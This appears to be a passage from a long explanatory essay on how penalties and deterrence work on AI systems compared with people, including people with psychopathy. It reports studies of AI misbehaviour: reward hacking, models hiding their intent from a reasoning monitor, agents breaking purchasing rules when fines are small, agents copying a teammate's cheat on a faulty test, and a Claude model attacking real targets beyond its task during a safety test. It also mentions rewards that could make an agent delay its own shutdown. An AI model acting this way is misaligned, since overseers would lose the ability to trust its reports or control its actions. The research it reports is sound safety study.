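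Mendota's staff rated each boy's behaviour every day, and a good day earned him privileges the next. This is almost the opposite of a prison sentence, which is severe but slow and uncertain. A boy who thinks little about next year can still care about tomorrow's privileges. He has to want them, much as Schmauk's prisoners wanted to keep their quarters, but he does not have to be afraid of anything.

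Frequent rewards for recent behaviour therefore have better support than harsher punishment, both in young children and in adolescent offenders. The likelihood of being caught seems to deter people more than the length of the sentence, and some evidence suggests this is also true of people with psychopathic traits. It is less clear how much of Mendota's success came from the privileges, since the boys also had more therapy and more contact with staff. Randomly assigning units to receive either the daily privileges or only the additional therapy would show how much the rewards contribute.

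## How artificial learners respond to penalties without feelings

An artificial system can respond to a penalty that is only a low score or a sentence in its instructions, even if it feels no pain. How the penalty works depends on when the system receives it.

Suppose a coding assistant, an AI system that writes and runs software, wrongly deletes a customer's files. If this happens in training, a low score leads to changes in the system's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, and makes similar deletions less likely. If the system is told in its instructions that each deleted file costs the company $500, it can take this into account when planning, but its parameters stay the same. If it deletes the files once the company is using it, the company may pay a fine or cut off the system's access. Neither changes the system itself unless someone retrains it or adds a record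 of the incident to its instructions or memory.

A driver who gets a speeding fine usually learns from it, remembers it and expects another. In an artificial system, any of these effects can occur without the others.

### Penalties in training

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards and penalties. The system's policy, π, gives the probability of each action open to it. In a basic method called policy gradient, the system acts, receives a reward R, and changes its parameters by an amount proportional to

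(R − b)∇log π

Here ∇log π is the change in the parameters that would most quickly make the chosen action more likely. The baseline, b, is usually an average of recent rewards. An action becomes more likely if it earns more than the baseline and less likely if it earns less. The difference R − b works much like the prediction error in models of human learning.

Suppose a language model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The table compares three ways of scoring the answers.

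| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average | R − b if right | R − b if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| +3 | +1 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −3 | −2.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

In all three rows, the model learns to give right answers and avoid wrong ones, even though a wrong answer earns a point in the second row and a right answer loses one in the third. Common methods for training language models subtract the average in this way, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) note in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*.

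Leaving out the baseline makes learning noisier but does not change its average direction. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π is Σπ∇log π = ∇Σπ = ∇1 = 0. Adding a constant to every reward therefore does not change the average update.

In Newman and Kosson's study, prisoners with psychopathy did worse than other prisoners when pressing a button could win money, but not when it could only prevent a loss. A policy-gradient learner with a separate baseline for each number shown would, on average, learn both versions of the task equally well if the sums were equal.

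The sign of a reward matters when an agent can end or prolong an episode. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step it spends in a maze, up to a limit of 100 steps. It loses 10 points if it leaves after 10 steps and 100 if it stays, so it learns to leave. If the designer adds 2 points to every step, leaving earns 10 points and staying earns 100, so it learns to stay. The robot receives nothing after the episode ends, so staying is better only if the remaining steps add up to more than zero. For the same reason, a designer who gives an agent a small reward for every minute it runs may accidentally train it to delay being switched off.

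### Learning from wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested how much a language model could learn from penalties alone. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, 7,500 training problems and had it answer each one eight times. One version of the training used only the wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and another used only the right answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems the model solved after each version.

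| Training | Solved on one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both (a standard method, PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 |

Penalties alone produced nearly all the improvement in the model's first tries. They also preserved the variety of its answers, which training on right answers reduced.

A penalty shifts probability from the penalised answer to the others, favouring those the model already rated as likely, without identifying the right one. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 12 a probability of 60 per cent, the right answer 14 a probability of 30 per cent, and another wrong answer, 16, a probability of 10 per cent. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, a penalty for 12 lowers the model's internal score for it in proportion to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The scores for 14 and 16 rise in proportion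 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The score for 14 rises three times as much as the score for 16 because the model already rated 14 three times as likely. If the model had given 14 almost no chance, the penalty would hardly have helped.

The same formula gives only a tiny push against an answer the model is almost certain of (0.99 × 0.01 for a probability of 99 per cent). Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it protects the ordinary grammar and vocabulary that wrong answers also contain, but it would also protect mistakes the model is confident about.

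These results are consistent with the finding that scores of +1 and −1 have the same effect on learning as scores of +3 and +1. Averaged over every possible answer, rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones would have the same effect, because the two probabilities add up to 1. But training relies on a few sampled answers. Rewarding the right answers in the sample makes them more likely, partly by taking probability from other right answers, while penalising the wrong ones leaves those alternatives open. The advantage of penalising wrong answers therefore comes from which examples the model learns from, not from the minus sign.

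Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that language models learned more from plausible wrong answers than from obvious errors. Training on correct examples alone did little to make the plausible wrong answers less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on such results by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning.

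A training penalty affects only what the grader detects, and many kinds of bad behaviour are harder to check than a maths answer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. A monitor could catch models doing this by reading their written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard on it, the models kept cheating but hid their intent in what they wrote. Stopping the cheating and hiding it both raise the reward, so the update rule can reinforce either one.

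### Calculated risks and constraints

A system can also avoid a penalty it has never received by calculating that an act would lose points on average. Suppose the act gains 10 points but has a probability p of also losing 100. Its average value is 10 − 100p, which is positive whenever p is below 10 per cent. The act is worth 5 points on average if p is 5 per cent, and −10 if p is 20 per cent.

Doubling the loss to 200 lowers the threshold to 5 per cent, but however large the loss, the act is still worthwhile if the risk is low enough. Concealment can also make the act worthwhile. With the original loss of 100, if hiding the evidence loses the learner 1 point and cuts the chance of the penalty from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the act is again worth 7 points.

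Designers can instead set a limit on harm. In constrained reinforcement learning, the system maximises its expected reward subject to the condition

expected cost ≤ d

The cost is a separate count of something unwanted, such as wrongly deleted files per job, and d is the highest average cost the designer will allow. Training usually enforces this limit with a multiplier, λ. The system maximises its reward minus λ times the cost, and λ rises when the average cost is above d and falls when it is below.

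During training, λ therefore acts as a penalty that adjusts itself. If deleting a file gains 10 points, a fixed penalty of 20 points is enough to prevent it. If a new kind of job makes the deletion worth 50 points, that penalty is too small, but λ keeps rising until deletions are back within the limit.

Several gaps remain. The limit applies to an average, so a d of 0.001 allows one deletion in every thousand jobs, and a system that maximises reward will tend to use that allowance where it gains the most. Setting d to zero removes the allowance, but deletions that nobody detects still aren't counted. λ also stops adjusting when training ends, so the limit may fail when breaking it would gain the system far more than it ever did in training.

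If the training carries over to new situations, the system can avoid the act even where a penalty is unlikely, because it no longer has to estimate its chance of being caught. This is closer to restraint than calculated deterrence is, though only tests in new situations can show whether the system still avoids the act.

### Penalties stated in words

Language models can also respond to penalties that exist only in their instructions. In an early experiment, described in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers instructed the models to maximise points, but warned that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain" of a stated intensity. Without the warning, each of the nine models chose 3 in all 50 runs.

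When the warning rated the pain from 1 to 10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 at low ratings and mostly switched to a lower number once the rating passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. Avoiding it meant giving up only one point, so the game was a weak test of how much a model would sacrifice to avoid pain.

The models were trained on a great deal of human writing about pain, which is enough to explain why they treated severe pain as worth avoiding. Keeling and colleagues warn that their experiment does not test whether the models can feel anything. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extended the experiment to rewards and penalties described without the words "pain" and "pleasure", since a model might be relying on what those words usually mean.

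A threat can also raise a model's self-reported motivation without improving its performance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a small Mistral model rated its motivation before a task at 86 when threatened with punishment, compared with 81 without the threat. Its performance was slightly lower with the threat, at 4.99 compared with 5.11.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve language models a more realistic choice. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. Its instructions included a regulation requiring suppliers to have environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The researchers varied the fine and the likelihood of an audit together. The last column here is calculated from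 their figures.

| Audit | Fine | Breaking the rule saves money if the chance of a fine is |
|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | $2,400 | below 100% |
| "possible" | $4,800 | below 50% |
| "likely" | $7,200 | below 33% |

When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash chose a certified supplier every time. It did so only 34 per cent of the time with a small, unlikely fine, and 100 per cent of the time with a large, likely one. Gemma 4's rate fell from 100 to 48 per cent with the small fine. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100 per cent.

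The recovery under the large fine looks like calculated deterrence, but the drop under the small one does not, since even a small fine makes breaking the rule more expensive than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of daycare centres in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. On this view, the fine made breaking the rule something to pay for rather than something forbidden. Alternatively, a model given only the rule may respond as if the consequences could be serious, while the small fine indicates that they are minor. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the fine and the likelihood of an audit independently.

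News of another company's fine had a large effect on some models. When the instructions described the regulation without stating it as a command, and the fine was small and unlikely, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 per cent of the time. Adding that a similar company had been fined raised this to 92 per cent. But when the employee making the request mentioned an urgent deadline, all twelve models complied at most 9 per cent of the time. Certified suppliers took about a week to deliver and the others two or three days, so the deadline gave the models another reason to break the rule.

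### Fines in groups of agents

Economists study sanctions with public-goods games, in which each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a shared pool. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) gives the standard payoff for player i:

payoff = e − c + (r/n) × total contributions

Here e is the player's endowment, c is the player's contribution, n is the number of players, and r is the factor by which the pool grows. With four players, 20 points each and r = 1.6, every point in the pool returns 0.4 points to each player. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32 points. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 points and the others each end with 24.

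People tend to contribute less as a public goods game goes on. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, contributions rose when players could spend points to take points away from one another. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave the same option to groups of language-model agents, which could spend 1 point to remove 3 from another agent. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, contributions in the last round were lower with punishment than without it. The shortfall was largest in the models that spent the most on punishing. Such models may not have the decline in contributions that punishment counters among people. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that contributions by Qwen 2.5 models of every size held steady or rose over the rounds, whereas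 people's fell.

Both studies used small models that anyone can download, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Some of Bin Tareaf's models contributed nearly everything without punishment, so sanctions could hardly raise their contributions. Small changes in wording also had large effects. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Bin Tareaf's results therefore show that a sanction that works on people may fail on such models, but not how a stronger model would respond.

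More reasoning does not necessarily bring more cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) studied public-goods games in which agents could spend points to sanction others. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that ordinary language models in that study contributed 69 to 94 per cent, while models trained to reason at length contributed 27 to 63 per cent and explicitly argued for free-riding. A player that cares only about its own score and expects no sanction does better by keeping its points, so better reasoning can lead it to contribute less.

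### Watching a cheat fail

Vaid's experiments, published in November 2026, tested how agents behave after seeing someone else's misconduct rejected. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass a test and required agents to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone.

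When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that an automatic check had accepted the result, 94 per cent of the agents cheated. Vaid then had a separate copy of GPT-5.6 Luna review each submission. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat in the record (59 of 172) still cheated. In a separate experiment, Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

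Code rejected for cheating still shows how to pass the test, and Vaid suggests that agents may have copied it for that reason. In most of the experiments, the automatic check also rejected honest code for failing the faulty test, so a rejection gave an agent little reason to think that honesty would do better. By contrast, the purchasing assistants in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment had an option that was certain to comply, which may be why another company's fine influenced some of them so strongly.

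The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna, but mostly before the check had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the record showed it as accepted.

None of this changed any model's parameters, so anything the agents learned lasted only as long as the text in their context. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. A sanction's effect would presumably fade in the same way unless someone told the new agent about it.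 *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that sanctions in a simulated town of Grok agents did not change the behaviour of the agents that received them, although the main offender's instructions had prompted it to create conflict.

### Deterring an agent that cannot be afraid

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law could nevertheless deter AI agents directly, because a sanction can work on any target that pursues goals and adjusts to obstacles. The threat of damages influences companies, which have no feelings either. An AI agent should likewise avoid an act if the sanction would set back its goals by more than the act would advance them.

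A sanction can deter an agent only if the agent learns of it and it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. This problem is much worse with AI agents, because a system can run as thousands of copies, hand work to other systems and disappear when the job is done. Arbel and colleagues propose that agents act through registered companies, owned by people but run by AI systems. The companies would hold the money and computing power that the agents need, and courts could take these away.

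Okamoto and colleagues' results give the argument some support, since several models complied more when a fine was large and likely. But a deadline or a manager's permission could outweigh the rule, and a small fine was sometimes worse than no fine. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to respond more consistently as they become more capable. Even if they do, they may also become better at avoiding detection, which would make penalties less likely and therefore weaker as a deterrent.

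Other scholars doubt that punishing AI systems is worthwhile. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, summarise several objections, including Joanna Bryson and colleagues' concern that companies would shift blame onto AI systems. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that punishing an AI system might discourage others from building similar ones, but prefer to make a designated person liable for its crimes. That person could then have the system retrained, whereas fining the system would not retrain it.

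*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) refers to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid its penalties. An agent deterred only by fines would be in the same position. If it stood to gain 10 by breaking the law and lose 100 if fined, it would break the law whenever it estimated the risk of a fine at below 10 per cent. The article considers designing agents that treat the law as a reason in itself and so comply even when a sanction is unlikely. Developers would have to create this disposition through training and instructions, because a fine gives an agent a reason to comply only where someone might impose one.

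## Whether AI systems resemble people with psychopathy

An AI agent that obeyed the law only when it expected a fine would look a lot like the popular idea of a psychopath. Journalists often make this comparison, and some researchers have tried to work out how far it holds. Some of them mean that AI systems feel nothing, while others mean that a system trained to reach a goal will use any means that work, which could be true whether or not the system had feelings.

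### Calculators without guilt

The legal scholar Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, compares AI systems with "subclinical" psychopaths rather than the prisoners studied in most of the research. Subclinical psychopaths have strong interpersonal and affective traits but are only mildly impulsive and antisocial. They can plan ahead and often do well in office jobs, especially in finance. Nerantzi limits the comparison to AI agents that choose whichever action best achieves an assigned goal, which is the standard textbook design.

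On this account, AI systems and people with psychopathy both lack moral emotions such as guilt, remorse and compassion, and both are good at choosing means to their ends. Economists have long imagined a person of this kind, *homo economicus*, who works out what serves his interests and does it. Such an agent, if its goal were to win at chess, would have no scruples about blackmailing its opponent if that would help.

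Nerantzi also describes how the two differ. People with psychopathy are conscious, can suffer and can reconsider their goals. There is too little evidence to call AI agents conscious, and they choose only how to pursue goals that others have set. AI agents lack guilt because they apparently feel nothing at all, whereas people with psychopathy lack it despite having the kind of nervous system that produces it in other people.

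Crable argues that this makes AI worse than human "sociopaths", because neither pain nor the fear of death inhibits an AI system. Those feelings may not inhibit it, but something else could. Several of the purchasing assistants in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment obeyed a rule more often when the fine for breaking it was large and likely, though nobody has shown that they feared the fine.

A lack of feeling also cannot explain why some AI systems behave worse than others. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw a cheat accepted, while nearly all the GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. If neither model feels anything, the difference must come from something else, such as their training.

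### Blaming an agent that feels no guilt

Nerantzi is mainly interested in responsibility. Courts generally hold people with psychopathy responsible for their crimes, because legal responsibility depends on whether defendants knew what they were doing and could tell right from wrong, not on whether they cared that it was wrong.

Some philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, think it is unfair to blame people for ignoring moral reasons they cannot respond to, because blame exposes them to resentment and censure. Others follow T. M. Scanlon in holding that a man who sees that his act will injure someone, and doesn't count that against it, has still made a judgement that others can ask him to justify.

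Most scholars deny that AI agents can be responsible, partly because these agents lack moral emotions. Nerantzi points out that this is hard to reconcile with the usual view that psychopathic defendants can be held responsible. Either the absence of guilt and compassion is also a reason to excuse those defendants, or it is not enough on its own to excuse a machine.

One argument for treating AI systems and people with psychopathy differently is that a machine cannot suffer, so punishment would mean nothing to it. But Nerantzi cites a 2016 study by Brislin and colleagues that linked psychopathy to higher pain tolerance, which raises the milder question of whether punishment means less to people with psychopathy. Whether to treat the two groups differently depends partly on the purpose of criminal law. If a conviction should accurately reflect how much blame someone deserves, courts need to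 know about the defendant's inner life. If the law exists to keep people cooperating, a society could decide to hold AI agents responsible because doing so was useful.

The case for excusing people with psychopathy depends on evidence that they don't really understand morality, and that evidence has weakened. Nerantzi relies on James Blair's 1995 study and takes it to show that they see every wrong as a breach of convention. Some of Blair's patients did say that hitting a child is wrong because it's "not socially acceptable". But in the test itself the patients made the opposite mistake, treating breaches of convention as moral wrongs.

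### The argument that superintelligence would be ruthless

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes works on the safety of "brain-like" AI, meaning systems that would learn from reward and plan ahead as brains do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities, will be "ruthless", meaning indifferent to people's welfare and to social norms except where they affect its own goals.

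1. An AI system that could build up an innovative company over many years, or invent a new branch of science, would do things that random actions would almost never achieve. There has to be some explanation of how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled person would do and does that. The other is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, in which the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them.
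3. Imitation does not make a system ruthless by default, because most of the people it imitates are not ruthless. But it cannot take a system far beyond what people already know.
4. A search for whatever works is ruthless by default. An aim such as "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".
5. A superintelligence would have to go far beyond human knowledge, so it would depend on consequentialism and be ruthless unless someone found a way to prevent it.

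Most people learn from reward and plan ahead without being ruthless, which looks like a counterexample to the claim that a machine that does both would be ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into a machine. Such a machine would therefore lack concern for others, and this would make it ruthless even if it felt fear, pain and desire.

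The best evidence for the fourth step comes from before language models became dominant, when systems that researchers trained with rewards often found loopholes in the scoring. Readers who commented on the essay mostly criticized the other steps.

One objection is that developers increasingly train language models with rewards, yet the models have not become generally ruthless. A reader who works with coding agents observed that an agent could pass a test by rewriting it, but usually fixes the code instead. Byrnes thinks such models still get nearly all their abilities from imitating human text. That reply will be harder to defend as training with rewards grows.

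Byrnes also sets a demanding standard for going beyond human knowledge. Millions of language models, sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years, would have to invent whole new sciences, one building on another, as people have since the Stone Age. Solving an open problem set by a mathematician doesn't show whether a model could meet this standard. Byrnes doubts that language models could. To do so, they would need some test of which new ideas to keep, and after enough rounds of selection that test would shape their behaviour more than the human writing they started from.

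One reader answered that human inventors did all this without becoming ruthless, so a model that had picked up human social habits might use them to guide its later learning. Another thought repeated training in good character would more likely than not keep such models decent. Byrnes was sceptical because this training relies on patterns in human writing, where people who promise to be honest usually are. The further a model moved from that writing, the less reason he would have to expect the training to work.

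A third reader argued that pretending to care doesn't work. People are good at spotting false friends, the reader said, so evolution favoured those who really cared, and developers can watch an AI system much more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes replied that a capable system could work out what its overseers wanted to see, and that punishing the bad thoughts they detected would teach it to hide them. Baker and colleagues' experiment with a monitor supports his point about punishment.

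Someone else pointed out that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would not have given up a pawn to save humanity, but would never have blackmailed Kasparov either, because it only evaluated chess positions. This is a useful correction to Nerantzi's chess example, since an agent needs a broad understanding of the world, as well as a goal and no scruples, to come up with blackmail. Byrnes accepts this but expects people to build systems with that understanding because they would be very valuable.

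The essay makes a good case that a search for whatever works will not produce restraint by itself. It is harder to say whether human habits would wear off during later training, because that depends on the details of systems that do not exist yet.

### Training models on personality questionnaires

In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California tried to produce something like psychopathy in language models. They studied three traits that often occur together: psychopathy, narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration) and Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation and flexible morals). They first measured these traits in people, then trained language models to describe themselves as having them.

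The researchers recruited 318 adults aged 19 to 77 online for the human sample. Participants filled in a 27-item questionnaire on the three traits and another on empathy. They also played games of risk and strategy, judged moral dilemmas and chose whether to mislead another person for money. Technical problems reduced the sample to 277 for some analyses.

The researchers then looked for the combination of measures that best predicted each trait. The best combination for psychopathy accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in scores, which is high for this field. But it used only two emotional scales from the empathy questionnaire, plus sex and age. The measures from the games, dilemmas and lies did not improve the prediction. People who describe themselves as callous on one questionnaire also describe themselves as unsympathetic on another, but this is little evidence of how they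 behave. The prediction for narcissism was worse than guessing the average score for everyone.

Lulla and colleagues say that affective dissonance, which includes taking pleasure in other people's pain, is the trait that connects all three. But in their own analysis of how the questionnaire scores were connected, ordinary concern for others was more central (1.21, against 1.00 for affective dissonance).

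For the second part, they fine-tuned seven language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, which means they gave the models a small amount of extra training. Each training example paired a statement from a personality questionnaire with an extreme answer, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". There were 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, though OpenAI's usage rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy statements from the training of its models. They also trained other versions on all three sets together, or on the opposite answers.

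The researchers tested each version five times with a trait questionnaire that shared no items with the training data. The table gives the averages for the unaltered models and for those trained on a single trait. The first four rows use a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Unaltered | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on Machiavellianism | Trained on narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 | 3.36 |
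| Machiavellianism score | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 | 3.81 |
| Narcissism score | 2.65 | 3.44 | 3.60 | 3.69 |
| Says it can tell what others feel | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.63 | 4.16 |
| Accepts harm that brings a greater benefit | 50% | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Accepts harm that brings no such benefit | 22% | 50% | 54% | 40% |
| Self-serving lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 1.62 |

Training on only a few dozen questionnaire answers made the models accept more harm and tell more lies, although no training example mentioned the dilemmas or the lying task. The training seems to have made the models generally nasty, and it did not produce psychopathy in particular. Models trained on Machiavellianism scored higher for psychopathy than those trained on psychopathy did, and those trained on psychopathy scored highest for Machiavellianism.

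Lulla and colleagues think the altered models closely mirror people with these traits, but the match is loose for psychopathy. The models trained on psychopathy accepted far more harm in the dilemmas, whereas people's answers to the dilemmas had not helped predict their psychopathy scores.

Personality questionnaires are useful for people because the answers roughly reflect how someone has behaved over many years. A model has no such past to report on. If it strongly agrees that it likes to manipulate others, that shows how it tends to answer such statements. The altered models had just learned to give extreme answers to similar statements, so their higher trait scores are unsurprising. The tests involving dilemmas and lies are better evidence, but the models answered them with a single number or a yes or no, and nobody could be harmed.

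The fine-tuning also made the models worse at following ordinary instructions, because they had adapted too closely to the short answers in their training. The researchers did not test them on the gambling and balloon games, in which a player learns from wins and losses. These games were the closest tasks to the experiments on punishment, so the study cannot show whether a model that describes itself as psychopathic also learns the way prisoners with psychopathy do.

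Other training can have similar effects without any mention of personality. Lulla told Crable about a model that was trained on a few wrong trivia answers, including that the capital of Germany is Paris, and then produced racist remarks and talk of killing people. Language models are trained on text about every sort of character, and a little more training can evidently bring out an unpleasant one. Training can also reduce unpleasant traits. The models trained on the opposite answers had an average trait score of 1.89, compared with about 2.5 for the unaltered models. That training used only 64 sentences, and reading so few would not make a person with psychopathy considerate.

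### A model that called the act harmful

A stronger test is how a model acts when it has a job to do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

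To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to AISI, telling it that the target was a real person uninvolved in the test did not make attacks less common. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially clear in Mythos 5.

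This is the closest that current AI has come to Cleckley's patients, who did wrong despite saying the right things. But the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It did not usually reason that the harm was real but unimportant. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August, AISI's researchers were still unsure when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, although the headline of Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) implies that it knew about the harm.

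The replays cannot settle this because their targets really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was true even when its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems right when the reasons are invalid, since a model could reach the same conclusion just as easily about real people. The belief is more excusable in some separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, where testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access and then connected it to the internet by mistake.

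People make excuses of this kind too. A man who finds a wallet may persuade himself that the owner is rich and won't miss the money. He needs the excuse because he would otherwise feel bad about keeping it, and someone without scruples wouldn't need one. A model's excuses may instead be a habit copied from human writing, or the result of training that penalised openly harmful reasoning more effectively than harmful acts.

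The gap between what the model said and what it did could also resemble the narrow attention that Newman described. A direct question makes the harm the focus of the task, whereas during an attack the focus is on the next step. Researchers could test this by interrupting a run just before the harmful act and asking the model whether the act would hurt anyone real. If the model said yes and carried on, the comparison with someone who knows and doesn't care would be much stronger. If it stopped, it had the knowledge but had not used it until asked.

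AISI reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs more often stated that the models were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might attack more often when they do not detect a test.

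### From a human disorder to a machine

Even a close resemblance in behaviour would not show that the causes were the same. Psychopathy occurs in human brains, where emotion normally helps with learning, attention and choice from infancy. When one part of such a system works badly, the parts that depend on it work badly too. If the pump fails in a car designed for power steering, the car becomes harder to steer than an old car that never had a pump.

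Nerantzi notes that Damasio's emotionally numb patient Elliot struggled with decisions as trivial as choosing a doctor's appointment. AI agents don't have this difficulty booking appointments, because their designers gave them ways to compare options that don't depend on emotion. Designers might also give them sources of restraint that don't depend on emotion, but the human evidence cannot show that they have done so or that it would be easy.

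How a system learned its behaviour probably matters more than whether it feels anything. A model that mainly imitates human writing will have picked up the habits of people who mostly have consciences, along with the ability to play people who don't. The Dark Triad study fits this description. A system that mainly learns from reward keeps whatever habits raised its score, which worries Byrnes. Current language models learn in both ways. Calling a model "psychopathic" hides this difference, since it might mean that the model has adopted a bad character or that its training rewarded harmful acts, and developers would have to correct these problems differently.

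People with psychopathy also generally pursue their own interests, whereas the agents that Nerantzi describes pursue goals that others give them. An agent that harms outsiders to finish a task for its user is more like an unscrupulous employee than a selfish one, and the user may not have wanted anyone harmed.

The comparison also combines evidence from different groups of people. Its picture of the psychopath as a cool, far-sighted calculator comes from descriptions of subclinical psychopaths. But much of the evidence that people with psychopathy lack moral feeling, including Blair's study, comes from prisoners and hospital patients, many of whom are impulsive and plan badly. Nerantzi chooses the subclinical group to avoid this problem, but then relies on research with patients to show that subclinical psychopaths lack moral understanding.

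The mismatch matters most for the research on punishment. An agent that calculated its gains and losses well would have stopped sooner than the men with psychopathy did in Newman's card game. Such an agent would be dangerous when it could gain by harming someone else and expected no penalty, and the card game does not test how anyone behaves in that situation.

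## Proposals to give AI fear, pain or concern for others

The argument about AI ends with the claim that a capable system needs an affect-like mechanism. Several research groups have designed one, and some have tested theirs. Most designs copy either self-protection or concern for other people.

### Machines with something to lose

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines that would have to keep themselves in working order. Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis, and Damasio thinks feelings began as signals of how well that process was working. Man and Damasio suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that rough handling would damage a robot and its sensors would detect the damage. The robot would then evaluate things by how they affected its own condition.

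A simple way to put this into numbers is to reward an action for bringing the machine closer to its ideal state:

reward = D before the action − D after it

Here D is the distance from the ideal. If a robot's battery should be at 100 per cent and is at 60, D is 40. Charging it to 90 reduces D to 10 and earns 30 points. A robot with a full battery would earn nothing from the same charger, much as food is not very rewarding to someone who has just eaten.

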